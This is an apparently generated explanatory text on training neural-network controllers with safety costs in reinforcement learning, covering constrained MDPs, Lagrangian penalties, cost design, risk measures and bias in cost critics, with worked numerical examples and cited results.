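# Training neural-network controllers with safety terms in the loss

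## Background: policies, rewards, costs and gradient steps

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A drone's controller, for instance, reads position and velocity and sets the rotor speeds. In a neural-network controller, a network computes the commands, and engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They usually use reinforcement learning, which suits problems where nobody can list the right command for every situation but a computer can score what happened. A program scores the results of the controller's actions, most often in a simulator, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

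A score that measures only how quickly a network finishes its task doesn't reward slowing down near people. Engineers can add a second score that measures unsafe behaviour and train the network on a combination of the two.

### Policy and return

At each time step, the controller receives the state s, a description of its situation, and outputs an action a. The policy, π_θ(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s when the network has weights θ. The network can be small. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) controlled simulated robots with a network that had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network output the mean of a normal distribution, and the algorithm drew each command at random from that distribution. This randomness is needed because an algorithm that learns by comparing actions has to try more than one.

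After each action the environment supplies a reward r, a number such as the distance moved towards a goal. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return J_R is the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

J_R(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

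### Cost, budget and the constrained problem

A cost c is a second number given at every step that measures unsafe behaviour. For example, it might be 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost, J_C, is defined like J_R, with costs in place of rewards. In the robot example, J_C without discounting is the average number of steps per episode in which the robot touches an obstacle. The cost budget d is the largest J_C the designer will accept, and a policy is feasible if its J_C is at most d.

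These pieces make up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. A problem with several safety requirements has several costs, each with its own budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) restates the basic result that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy needs no memory of the past, though it may have to randomise. To see why randomising can help, suppose a fast route costs 6, a slow one costs 2 and the budget is 4. Always taking the fast route exceeds the budget, and always taking the slow one leaves half of it unused. Choosing between them by coin toss uses exactly 4 on average.

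Achiam (2021) argues in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that more reward is always better, but a safety requirement generally has a point at which the system meets it, and lowering the cost further brings no useful gain. A separate budget lets the designer set that point in advance, for example at four obstacle contacts per episode. Nobody can work out before training which penalty per contact will keep a robot within that limit.

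### Gradient steps and the policy gradient theorem

Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. The gradient ∇J_R(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the rate at which the return rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights at once:

θ_new = θ + α∇J_R(θ)

The learning rate α is a positive number. If it is small enough, a gradient step raises the return by about α times the squared length of the gradient. This estimate assumes that the return is linear near the current weights, but a large step can land where the slope has changed direction. Most software minimises a "loss" rather than maximising an objective, so the code contains −J_R, and adding a safety term to the loss is the same as subtracting a cost from the objective.

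Computing ∇J_R looks hard, because the return depends on the physics of the machine and its surroundings, and the algorithm often has no formula for these. The policy gradient theorem gets around the problem:

∇J_R(θ) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · A_R(s_t, a_t) ]

In words: run the current policy and look at every time step t. The factor ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more probable. The factor A_R(s_t, a_t) is the advantage of that action, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. Multiply the two, discount by γᵗ, add up over the episode and average over episodes. (Practical estimators, including the one that Schulman and colleagues give, usually leave out the γᵗ.)

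The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the other terms have zero gradient with respect to θ. The algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of the physics, using a record of states, actions and rewards and the derivatives of its own network.

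A controller with a single weight θ illustrates the theorem. It chooses between "fast", for a reward of 10, and "slow", for a reward of 6, and picks "fast" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the two actions are equally likely and the average reward is 8, so their advantages are +2 and −2. The slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is +0.5 for "fast" and −0.5 for "slow". Multiplying each advantage by its slope gives +1 for both actions, so the average is also +1. Differentiating the expected return, 6 + 4p, with respect to θ gives the same slope. "Slow" contributes as much as "fast" because making it less probable also means raising θ.

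### Advantages, critics and PPO

The theorem would still hold with raw rewards in place of advantages. In the example, the products would then be 5 and −3, which also average 1. But an algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, and estimates that vary between 5 and −3 are far noisier than estimates that are always 1. Subtracting the average reward removes noise without changing the expected gradient.

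That average is unknown in real problems, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm fits the critic to the rewards that followed each state. These methods are called "actor-critic", where the policy is the actor. To handle safety, the algorithm adds a cost critic, which predicts future cost in the same way and yields a cost advantage A_C. Replacing A_R with A_C in the theorem gives the cost gradient g_c, the direction that raises J_C fastest. The reward gradient, which uses A_R, is written g_r.

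A plain policy-gradient method takes one step per batch of episodes and throws the batch away. Taking many steps on the same batch would save data, but the data come from the old policy and mislead more as the new one moves away from it. Schulman and colleagues observed that this often produced destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tracks the ratio ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t), which starts at 1, and maximises

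E[ min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

With ε = 0.2, an action's term in the objective stops increasing once the probability of a good action has risen by 20% or that of a bad action has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum leaves changes in the wrong direction unclipped, so the gradient can still undo them.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scored results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, because training left the policy much worse than random on HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot. PPO is now a common base for training with safety costs, but its clipping is designed to discourage large changes in action probabilities, not to limit J_C, and even small changes can be dangerous.

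### One objective for reward and cost

To train on reward and cost together, an algorithm can use the Lagrangian of the constrained problem:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ( J_C(θ) − d )

The penalty weight λ is zero or positive. For a given λ, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is g_r − λg_c. The reward term moves the weights towards more reward, regardless of danger, and the cost term moves them towards less cost, regardless of the task. On its own, the cost term might well produce a robot that stands still. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint, because a unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings at least λ units of reward.

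The budget d does not depend on θ, so it does not appear in this gradient. With λ fixed, the optimal weights are the same whether the budget is 4 or 400. The budget affects the controller only if λ is adjusted based on how J_C compares with d. When training makes this adjustment, λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

The objective is equivalent to replacing the reward at each step with r − λc, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can optimise it with little change. Implementations often still keep separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed.

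A one-parameter example makes the pull of each part easy to follow. Let θ be the speed of a delivery robot, with

J_R = 10θ − θ², J_C = θ², d = 4

The return increases with speed, minus a penalty for energy use. The cost grows with the square of speed, as collision energy does. The gradients are g_r = 10 − 2θ for the return and g_c = 2θ for the cost.

| θ | Return J_R | Cost J_C | g_r | g_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
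| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

Training on reward alone converges to θ = 5, where the return is 25 and the cost is also 25, more than six times the budget. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps move θ to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and the third exceeds the budget with a cost of about 5.95. The best θ within the budget is 2, the highest speed it permits, with a return of 16. Meeting the budget therefore reduces the return by 9. The reward gradient at θ = 2 is still 6, so θ will stay there only if something cancels that gradient.

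Real training is harder than this speed example because the algorithm has only noisy gradient estimates from sampled episodes, rather than exact gradients, and because the return of a network with thousands of weights may have many peaks rather than one.

### Safety terms and run-time filters

A safety term in the loss affects the weights during training. After training, the weights stay fixed and the loss is no longer used to check what the controller does. A run-time filter acts while the controller is in use. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes it as a separate mechanism that intercepts each proposed action and, if the action would break a constraint, modifies or overrides it before the machine carries it out. The filter does this regardless of how the controller was trained. In the speed example, a filter would cut every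 command to 2 and leave the weight at 5.

A budget on J_C limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each one. A controller that has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 400 in the other averages exactly 4, so it satisfies a budget of d = 4. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) because they can permit such rare catastrophes on individual runs. The paper's ideal filter replaces an action only if it would take the machine to a state from which it cannot remain safe indefinitely. The paper proves that a policy trained and used behind such a filter can match the long-run return of the best safe policy. It also reports no violations during training on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

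The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is a strong assumption for a complicated machine. As Kushwaha and colleagues point out, filters tend to rely on a model of the dynamics, a safe set fixed beforehand or an outside supervisor. A safety term needs only a cost number at each step, which is the main reason to use one when none of these is available. An engineer can also combine the two approaches. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself with PPO. The reward contains a fixed penalty for every violation and a second penalty that grows with the square of the filter's change to the original command, so that the filter learns to change commands no more than necessary.

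### Origins

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the theory of constrained problems for a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. For small problems with a known model, linear programming finds the optimal policy directly. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, introduced learning from experience. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic Algorithms*, credit this as the first actor-critic method for CMDPs, and note that its convergence proof covered only look-up tables, with a separate entry for every state. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, replaced the tables with parameterised functions,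 which can cover far more states. The move to deep networks accelerated in 2017, when Achiam and co-workers published Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed to keep every update within the budget, and used it to train networks with thousands of weights to control simulated walking robots.

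## Writing a safety requirement as a cost

Training with a safety term needs a numerical cost at every step, so a requirement such as "do not hit obstacles" must first be written as a formula. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that existing car safety standards, such as ISO 26262, contain no definition of safety that an engineer could turn into a reward function, so engineers choose a formula themselves. Their choice affects how quickly a policy learns to avoid obstacles and what it learns to do instead of hitting them.

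### Four ways to score a collision

Let x be the distance in metres between a robot and the nearest obstacle. In a simulator x can be slightly negative, because many physics engines let two bodies overlap a little and then push them apart. Here are four possible costs:

- **Binary:** c = 1 if x ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.
- **Hinge on distance:** c = max(0, m − x), where m is a safety margin, here 0.3 metres.
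- **Penetration depth:** c = max(0, −x).
- **Termination:** the episode ends at the first contact, with a single cost K.

| Situation | x | Binary | Hinge | Depth | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape | −0.001 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.001 | K, episode ends |
| Hard crash | −0.02 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | K, episode ends |

The binary cost needs only a contact sensor. The policy gradient compares actions by the costs that follow them and never differentiates the cost, so the jump at x = 0 is harmless in itself. But if a policy touches an obstacle in 1% of episodes, about 82% of 20-episode batches contain no contact and therefore no differences in cost to compare. The review similarly criticizes penalties that apply only on collision, because they score a near-collision the same as safer driving. A policy trained this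 way may pass within a millimetre of obstacles. The binary cost also gives it no incentive to brake before an unavoidable impact, and a fast bounce can even have a lower total cost than a slow slide because it lasts fewer steps.

A hinge raises the cost whenever an action takes the robot within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, so even a batch without contacts is informative. The drawback is that it penalises being near things even when that is safe, so the robot may take long detours or refuse a doorway that it could fit through. The hinge also barely separates a near miss from a crash. Two steps at a distance of 0.05 metres add 0.5 to the cost, while one step of hard crash adds 0.32. Some designs use a steeper curve, such as the exponential penalty in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), which is high around an obstacle and almost vanishes elsewhere.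 Others replace distance with time to collision, which takes speed into account. A car five metres from a wall has five seconds at 1 m/s and a quarter of a second at 20 m/s.

A cost based on penetration depth penalizes a crash more than a scrape, here by a factor of 20. Like the binary cost, it is zero until contact, and it barely penalizes leaning gently on a wall.

Termination also removes all the reward that the rest of the episode would have brought. If rewards are positive, this deters crashes even with K = 0. If the robot instead loses 0.01 per step to encourage speed, the effect reverses. A lost robot with 500 steps left would lose 5 by continuing, so it does better by crashing if a crash subtracts only 3 from the objective. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes more generally how penalties can lead an agent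 to end the episode as soon as possible, and how bonuses can lead it to delay the end.

Designers often combine several shapes of penalty. The racing agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) receives a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and a second penalty that depends on the difference in speed.

### What the budget limits

Once every step has a cost, the designer still has to choose which summary of the costs to limit. The constrained problem limits the expected total, so it can treat frequent minor damage and a rare crash as equally bad. For example, suppose two policies each run for 100 episodes with a mean cost of 1 per episode. Policy A scratches something in every episode, at a cost of 1 each time. Policy B has 99 episodes with no cost and one crash that costs 100.

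| | Policy A: 100 scratches | Policy B: one crash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with any contact | 100% | 1% |
| Episodes with a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5 episodes | 1 | 20 |

A budget on expected cost treats the two policies as equal. A limit on the probability of any contact favours B, and a limit on the worst episodes favours A. The choice of constraint therefore depends on whether scratches or crashes matter more, which the designer has to decide because no algorithm can.

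The last row of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level. For a fraction α, CVaR is the average cost of the worst α of episodes, and it has a convenient formula:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[ max(0, C − η) ] }

C is the total cost of one episode, and the best η is the cost at which the worst fraction α of episodes begins. For policy B with α = 0.05, the best η is 0, which gives 0 + 20 × 1 = 20. Limiting CVaR makes training more sensitive to rare disasters. It also makes the gradient noisier, because only about one episode in 20 contributes to the average.

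A limit on expected total cost remains one of the most popular safety constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, including some that must hold in every episode or even at every step. They say expected total cost is popular because it has the same form as the return, which suits Lagrangian methods.

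Wachi and colleagues also show how an expected total can control the probability of ever failing. Count each unsafe step as 1. Any episode that fails contains at least one unsafe step, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[ number of unsafe steps ]

Every failed episode contains at least one unsafe step, so a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, on average, guarantees that at most 5% of episodes fail. But the budget can also rule out policies that meet the 5% limit. For example, a policy that fails in 2% of episodes and stays in contact for 10 steps each time averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode, which is four times the budget.

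Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much return this waste can cost. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state of the episode lies in a given safe set. They then compare this limit with two limits on the average share of safe steps. Take episodes of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05:

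- Requiring 99.995% of steps to be safe is the strict budget above, 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. Every policy that meets it is 95%-safe.
- Requiring 95% of steps to be safe is looser than the probability limit. It would accept 50 unsafe steps in every single episode.

The best return under the probability limit is at least as high as under the strict budget. The gap is at most about λ*δ, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the strict problem and measures how hard that budget is to meet. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy.

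Training directly on the probability that a whole episode is safe requires a new gradient, because that probability is not a sum of step costs. Chen and colleagues derived one that replaces the advantage with a factor of 1 if the episode stayed safe throughout and 0 if it did not. An episode with a single violation therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, so they also built a version that uses an estimate of the probability of staying safe from each step onwards.

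They tested both versions on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that had to stay within a speed limit of 0.9 for the whole flight in 95% of flights. Without a constraint, 84.3% of flights complied. A conventional cumulative constraint raised this to 89.0%, the first probability gradient to 93.3% and the second to 95.3%. Only the second gradient met the target, and its return stayed close to that of the unconstrained lander.

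The evidence for a better trade-off is mixed on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. With a simulated car, the probabilistic method reached 99.06% safety and a return of 14.62, while the cumulative method reached 89.38% and 7.85. With a simpler point robot, the probabilistic method was again safer (94.30% against 89.39%), but the difference in return (6.76 against 5.63) was small compared with the variation of about 6 between runs. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the differences.

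There are simpler ways to limit a probability. If contact incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted J_C equals the probability of contact, and ordinary methods apply. Assigning the whole episode a single cost of 0 or 1 has the same effect without ending it early. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses such episode-level costs to train policies for a gridworld, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning.

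### Constraints instead of reward engineering

The usual alternative to a budget is reward engineering, in which the designer subtracts a weighted penalty for each unwanted behaviour and adjusts the weights by trial and error. Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft measured how this approach scales. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one policy for each combination.

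With only the marker requirement, every policy met it and many also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 policies met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 policies did. A finer grid or an expert's guess might have produced weights that worked, but the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each new requirement.

They propose stating the rates directly. Each cost is an indicator c, which is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, so the expected discounted sum is a known constant times the probability of the behaviour at a typical step. Dividing by the constant turns the budget into a rate. "At most 1% of steps on lava" becomes a budget of 0.01, and the algorithm finds the weights. Budgets for other costs are harder to set. For the hinge above, a designer would probably have to train an unconstrained policy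 first to learn what total is normal. To require a behaviour rather than forbid it, the designer replaces c with 1 − c and keeps the rest of the method unchanged.

However, a rate doesn't measure severity, so a step at the edge of the lava counts the same as one in the middle. That matters little for a game character, but for a robot it brings back the problem of counting a scratch the same as a crash.

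### Learning a cost from comparisons

Some requirements are hard to write as a formula. For example, a passenger can recognise an uncomfortable or risky manoeuvre without being able to define one. A network can then learn the cost from human judgements, or a vision-language model can score the behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses two kinds of label, one for which of two recorded episodes is safer and one for whether each episode is acceptable.

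Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. A network assigns a cost to each step, and Ĉ(τ) is the total for episode τ. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers episode 1 to episode 2 at

P(τ₁ preferred) = σ( Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁) ), σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The acceptability labels set the zero point so that acceptable episodes score below 0 and unacceptable ones above it, which makes the budget 0.

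A model can get every label right and still produce an unsafe policy. Suppose the budget is 20, three episodes each have a true cost of 10, and a fourth has a true cost of 100. The mean cost is 32.5, which is over the budget. A network that scores these episodes −10, −10, −10 and +5 has ranked and classified them correctly, but its mean score is −6.25, so training treats the policy as safe. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often have long tails like this, because one collision tends to lead to more, and that the plain model underestimates these costs.

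The correction is a "dead zone" of width δ (unrelated to the failure probability above). The loss now pushes the scores of unacceptable episodes above δ instead of 0. With δ = 1, the upward push on an unacceptable episode that currently scores 1 grows from σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 to σ(0) = 0.5. Another loss term rewards variation between the predicted costs, since nearly equal costs give the policy little to learn from. During policy training, the method adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in newly labelled ones.

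The table gives return and true cost on three navigation tasks, averaged over five runs. The methods in all three columns use PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a cost term and a Lagrange multiplier. The method in the first column has access to the true cost.

| Task (budget) | True cost given: return / cost | Plain Bradley–Terry: return / cost | With dead zone: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 |
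| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 |

The plain model's policies exceeded the budget every time, while the corrected model's never did, though their return on Push was a third lower. Accuracy on the labels poorly predicted whether a policy would stay within the budget. On Button, the plain model was more accurate than the corrected one (82% versus 80%), yet its policy exceeded the budget by a quarter.

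A program with access to the true costs, not a person, answered all 20,000 queries in these robot experiments, and it made no errors. Of those queries, 18,000 concerned episodes from an agent trained on the true cost. Human judges would be less consistent, and a designer without a cost function would have no such agent. The experiments therefore show that the correction works with error-free labels, which is an easier problem than the one it was meant to solve. The result also depends on δ, since a value of 2 made the policies too cautious.

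### Policies that exploit the cost and policies that stand still

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a car-racing agent that was rewarded for progress along the track. With no penalty for touching walls, the agent scraped along the wall in sharp curves instead of braking, which was a good solution to the problem as written.

The team then added a fixed penalty for wall contact. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill, because a stationary car never hits a wall. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy, worked better. The penalty for touching a wall at 50 m/s is then 100 times the penalty at 5 m/s. This may have worked because the agent can bump into walls slowly with little penalty while it learns to steer, but grinding along them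 at high speed is no longer worthwhile. The later Gran Turismo 7 agent still needed a separate penalty to discourage it from using collisions with barriers to change direction quickly.

A short calculation shows why a fixed penalty can fail in both directions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the returns G for a car that idles, one that crashes and one that succeeds, and finds the success rate p at which driving is worth exactly as much as idling:

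p = (G_idle − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

If idling scores 0, success scores 5 and a crash scores −10, the break-even success rate is 2/3, so a car that crashes on 30% of its trips still scores better than a parked one. With a crash at −100, the break-even rate rises to about 95%. An untrained policy that crashes half the time then does best by parking, and once parked it collects no experience of driving well. For one published reward function, the break-even point was one collision per 0.11 km, so a car that crashed every 120 metres would score better than one that stayed put.

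A budget reduces the pressure to freeze by letting the policy incur a certain amount of cost without penalty, but it does not remove that pressure entirely. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, their agent satisfied them all with trivial behaviour and never learned to reach the goal, since any move towards it broke a constraint first. They then added success as a further constraint, which gave the agent a reason to pass through policies that temporarily broke the others, and it reached the goal in 99% of episodes.

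A wrong cost can have the same effect. RLSF, a method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, learns a binary cost for each step. On Button, its policy ended with a return of −2.01 and a true cost of 4.26, about a tenth of the budget of 40. The learned cost for that policy was 78, so training kept penalising a robot that was already far safer than the budget required. A budget that is too small can also have this effect, even when the cost is correct. With a budget of 20, returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for every method.

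A frozen policy is easy to spot in the training record because its cost is far below the budget and its return is close to that of a controller that does nothing. A policy that exploits the cost is harder to detect because its return is high and its cost is within budget, as in a successful run. The engineer has to watch recordings or log quantities that the cost leaves out, such as wall contacts, speed at impact and the closest approach to a person.

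## Computing the gradients of reward and cost

Once every step has a cost, the training algorithm has to estimate the gradients g_r and g_c, which measure how each network weight affects total reward and total cost. Algorithms estimate the update direction g_r − λg_c in three ways, which differ in what they have to differentiate.

| Method | Loss to minimise | What must have a usable derivative |
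|---|---|---|
| Sampled policy gradient | PPO's objective, negated, with a combined advantage | The policy |
| Off-policy critics | −Q_r + λQ_c | The policy and two critics |
| Differentiable simulation | The sum of the losses at each step | The policy, the physics and the loss |

The penalty weight λ is treated here as a given number. How training adjusts it is a later topic.

### Sampled policy gradients

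PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step. It then fits the reward critic V_R and the cost critic V_C. In the simplest version, without discounting, the cost advantage of an action that leads from state s to state s′ is

A_C = c + V_C(s′) − V_C(s)

The reward advantage has the same form. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and raises the predicted future reward from 10 to 11, so A_R = 1 + 11 − 10 = 2. The action has no immediate cost, but it moves the robot closer to an obstacle, which raises the predicted future cost from 2 to 3.5. Then A_C = 0 + 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. The cost critic thus lets training discourage an action several steps before the collision it leads to.

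The algorithm merges the two advantages into one number:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

It puts A into PPO's clipped objective in place of the ordinary advantage, and the loss is that objective with its sign reversed. A positive A makes the action more probable and a negative A makes it less probable. For the action above, the result depends on λ:

| λ | A_R − λA_C | Combined advantage A | Effect on the action |
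|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Reinforced |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Weakly reinforced |
| 4/3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | −1 | −0.33 | Discouraged |
| 10 | −13 | −1.18 | Strongly discouraged |

The sign changes at λ = A_R/A_C = 4/3, where the extra reward equals λ times the extra cost. Dividing by 1 + λ never changes the sign, but it limits the size of the update, because A approaches −A_C as λ grows. Without the division, the same action would have an advantage of −13 at λ = 10, and raising λ would act like raising the learning rate. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a code library for safe reinforcement learning, gives this calculation in two lines of code.

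This method never differentiates the cost, so the cost can be any number that a simulator can output. It also measures the total cost of fresh episodes directly, so it can compare a reliable figure with the budget. The disadvantage is that it needs a lot of data. SafePO trains for 10 million steps in most of its experiments and for 100 million with Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot.

### Off-policy critics

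Off-policy algorithms save data by storing past steps in a replay buffer and training on them many times. The stored actions came from older policies, so the critics must predict what follows a particular action, not just a particular state. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) take the action as an input. To train the cost critic, the algorithm draws a stored step and moves Q_c(s, a) towards the target

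y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The actor, which is the policy network, then minimises

J(θ) = E_s[ −Q_r(s, π_θ(s)) + λQ_c(s, π_θ(s)) ]

This is the loss of TD3-Lagrangian, whose policy outputs a single action for each state. SAC-Lagrangian uses a random policy and a slightly longer loss:

J(θ) = E[ β log π_θ(a | s) − min(Q_r1(s, a), Q_r2(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a) ]

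The first term, with weight β, keeps the policy random enough to explore. Taking the lower of two reward critics' outputs counteracts predictions that are too high.

In both losses, the gradient passes from the critics to the action and then to the controller's weights. Suppose that in some state the critics have learned the formulas of the speed example, Q_r = 10a − a² and Q_c = a², where a is the speed. At a = 3 and λ = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to speed is −4 + 6 = 2, so a gradient step lowers the speed. The algorithm doesn't have to try a slower speed first, because the critics' slopes give the direction of the change. A binary cost also works, because the cost critic is a smooth network that predicts average future cost.

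Some designs replace λQ_c with a hinge. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a power-grid controller with the penalty max(0, Q_c − ε), which is zero until the predicted cost Q_c exceeds a tolerance ε. The penalty's gradient is also zero below ε, so the penalty affects training only if the critic can predict costs above ε. The paper's cost critic outputs values strictly between 0 and 1, and ε is set to 1, so the hinge would never contribute to the gradient.

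### Why cost critics predict too little cost

The actor's loss pushes actions towards the lowest predicted cost. Every critic makes errors, and the lowest of several predictions is disproportionately likely to be too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's error on each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the lower of the two predictions is 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost always 8.

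The error also spreads to earlier states. The prediction for the chosen action is part of the target y for the previous step, so an underestimate of the cost in one state lowers the predictions for the states that lead to it. The predicted cost of a risky shortcut can then be too low even many steps before the controller reaches it.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured the critic's error in SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks by running the current policy for 100 episodes during training and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. The predictions were far too low, and the policies kept to the budget poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) averaged 1,000 episodes for each comparison and found consistent underestimates in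 Constrained Policy Optimization and PID-Lagrangian, which both collect new data for each update. Old data can therefore make the underestimation worse, but it is not the only cause.

Reward critics have the opposite bias, which usually does less harm. Adding 5 to every reward prediction leaves the slopes unchanged, so the actor's update stays the same. Subtracting 5 from every cost prediction also leaves the slopes unchanged, but off-policy methods often compare the predicted cost with the budget when they adjust λ. With a budget of 25, a policy with a true cost of 29 then appears to have a cost of 24, and λ falls when it should rise. Wu and colleagues and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) both point out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost critic also has to get the amount right.

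### Correcting the cost critic

The standard way to reduce overestimation in reward critics is to train several and use the lowest prediction. For cost critics, the harmful bias is underestimation, which this method makes worse. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compares three ways of combining an ensemble of cost critics when computing targets. The minimum led to dangerous violations, the maximum overestimated costs and produced worse policies, and the average gave the best balance.

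Wu and colleagues add a safety margin to the average:

Q_c^upper = mean + k × standard deviation

Suppose four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. With k = 0.5 the corrected cost is 22.1, which is within a budget of 25, and with k = 2 it is 25.5, which is over. The margin, k times the standard deviation, is largest where the critics' predictions differ most, typically because there is little data. When the team set k to 0, violations rose markedly, and on two navigation tasks the final policies never met the budget. A very large k reduced the return instead. On one of those two tasks, where costs were rare, even the corrected predictions did not exceed the true costs early in training, probably because critics trained on very few collisions can make similar predictions that are all too low.

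In another approach, each critic predicts a range of possible outcomes. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) use this approach in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Their method, COX-Q, pools the outcomes that several critics predict, sorts them and discards the lowest ones for cost and the highest ones for reward. If the pooled costs are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 40, the mean is 10. Without the two lowest values, it is about 16.7. Discarding more values makes the estimates more cautious. Li and colleagues warn that their method cannot control the cost incurred during data collection while the critics are still inaccurate, especially early in training.

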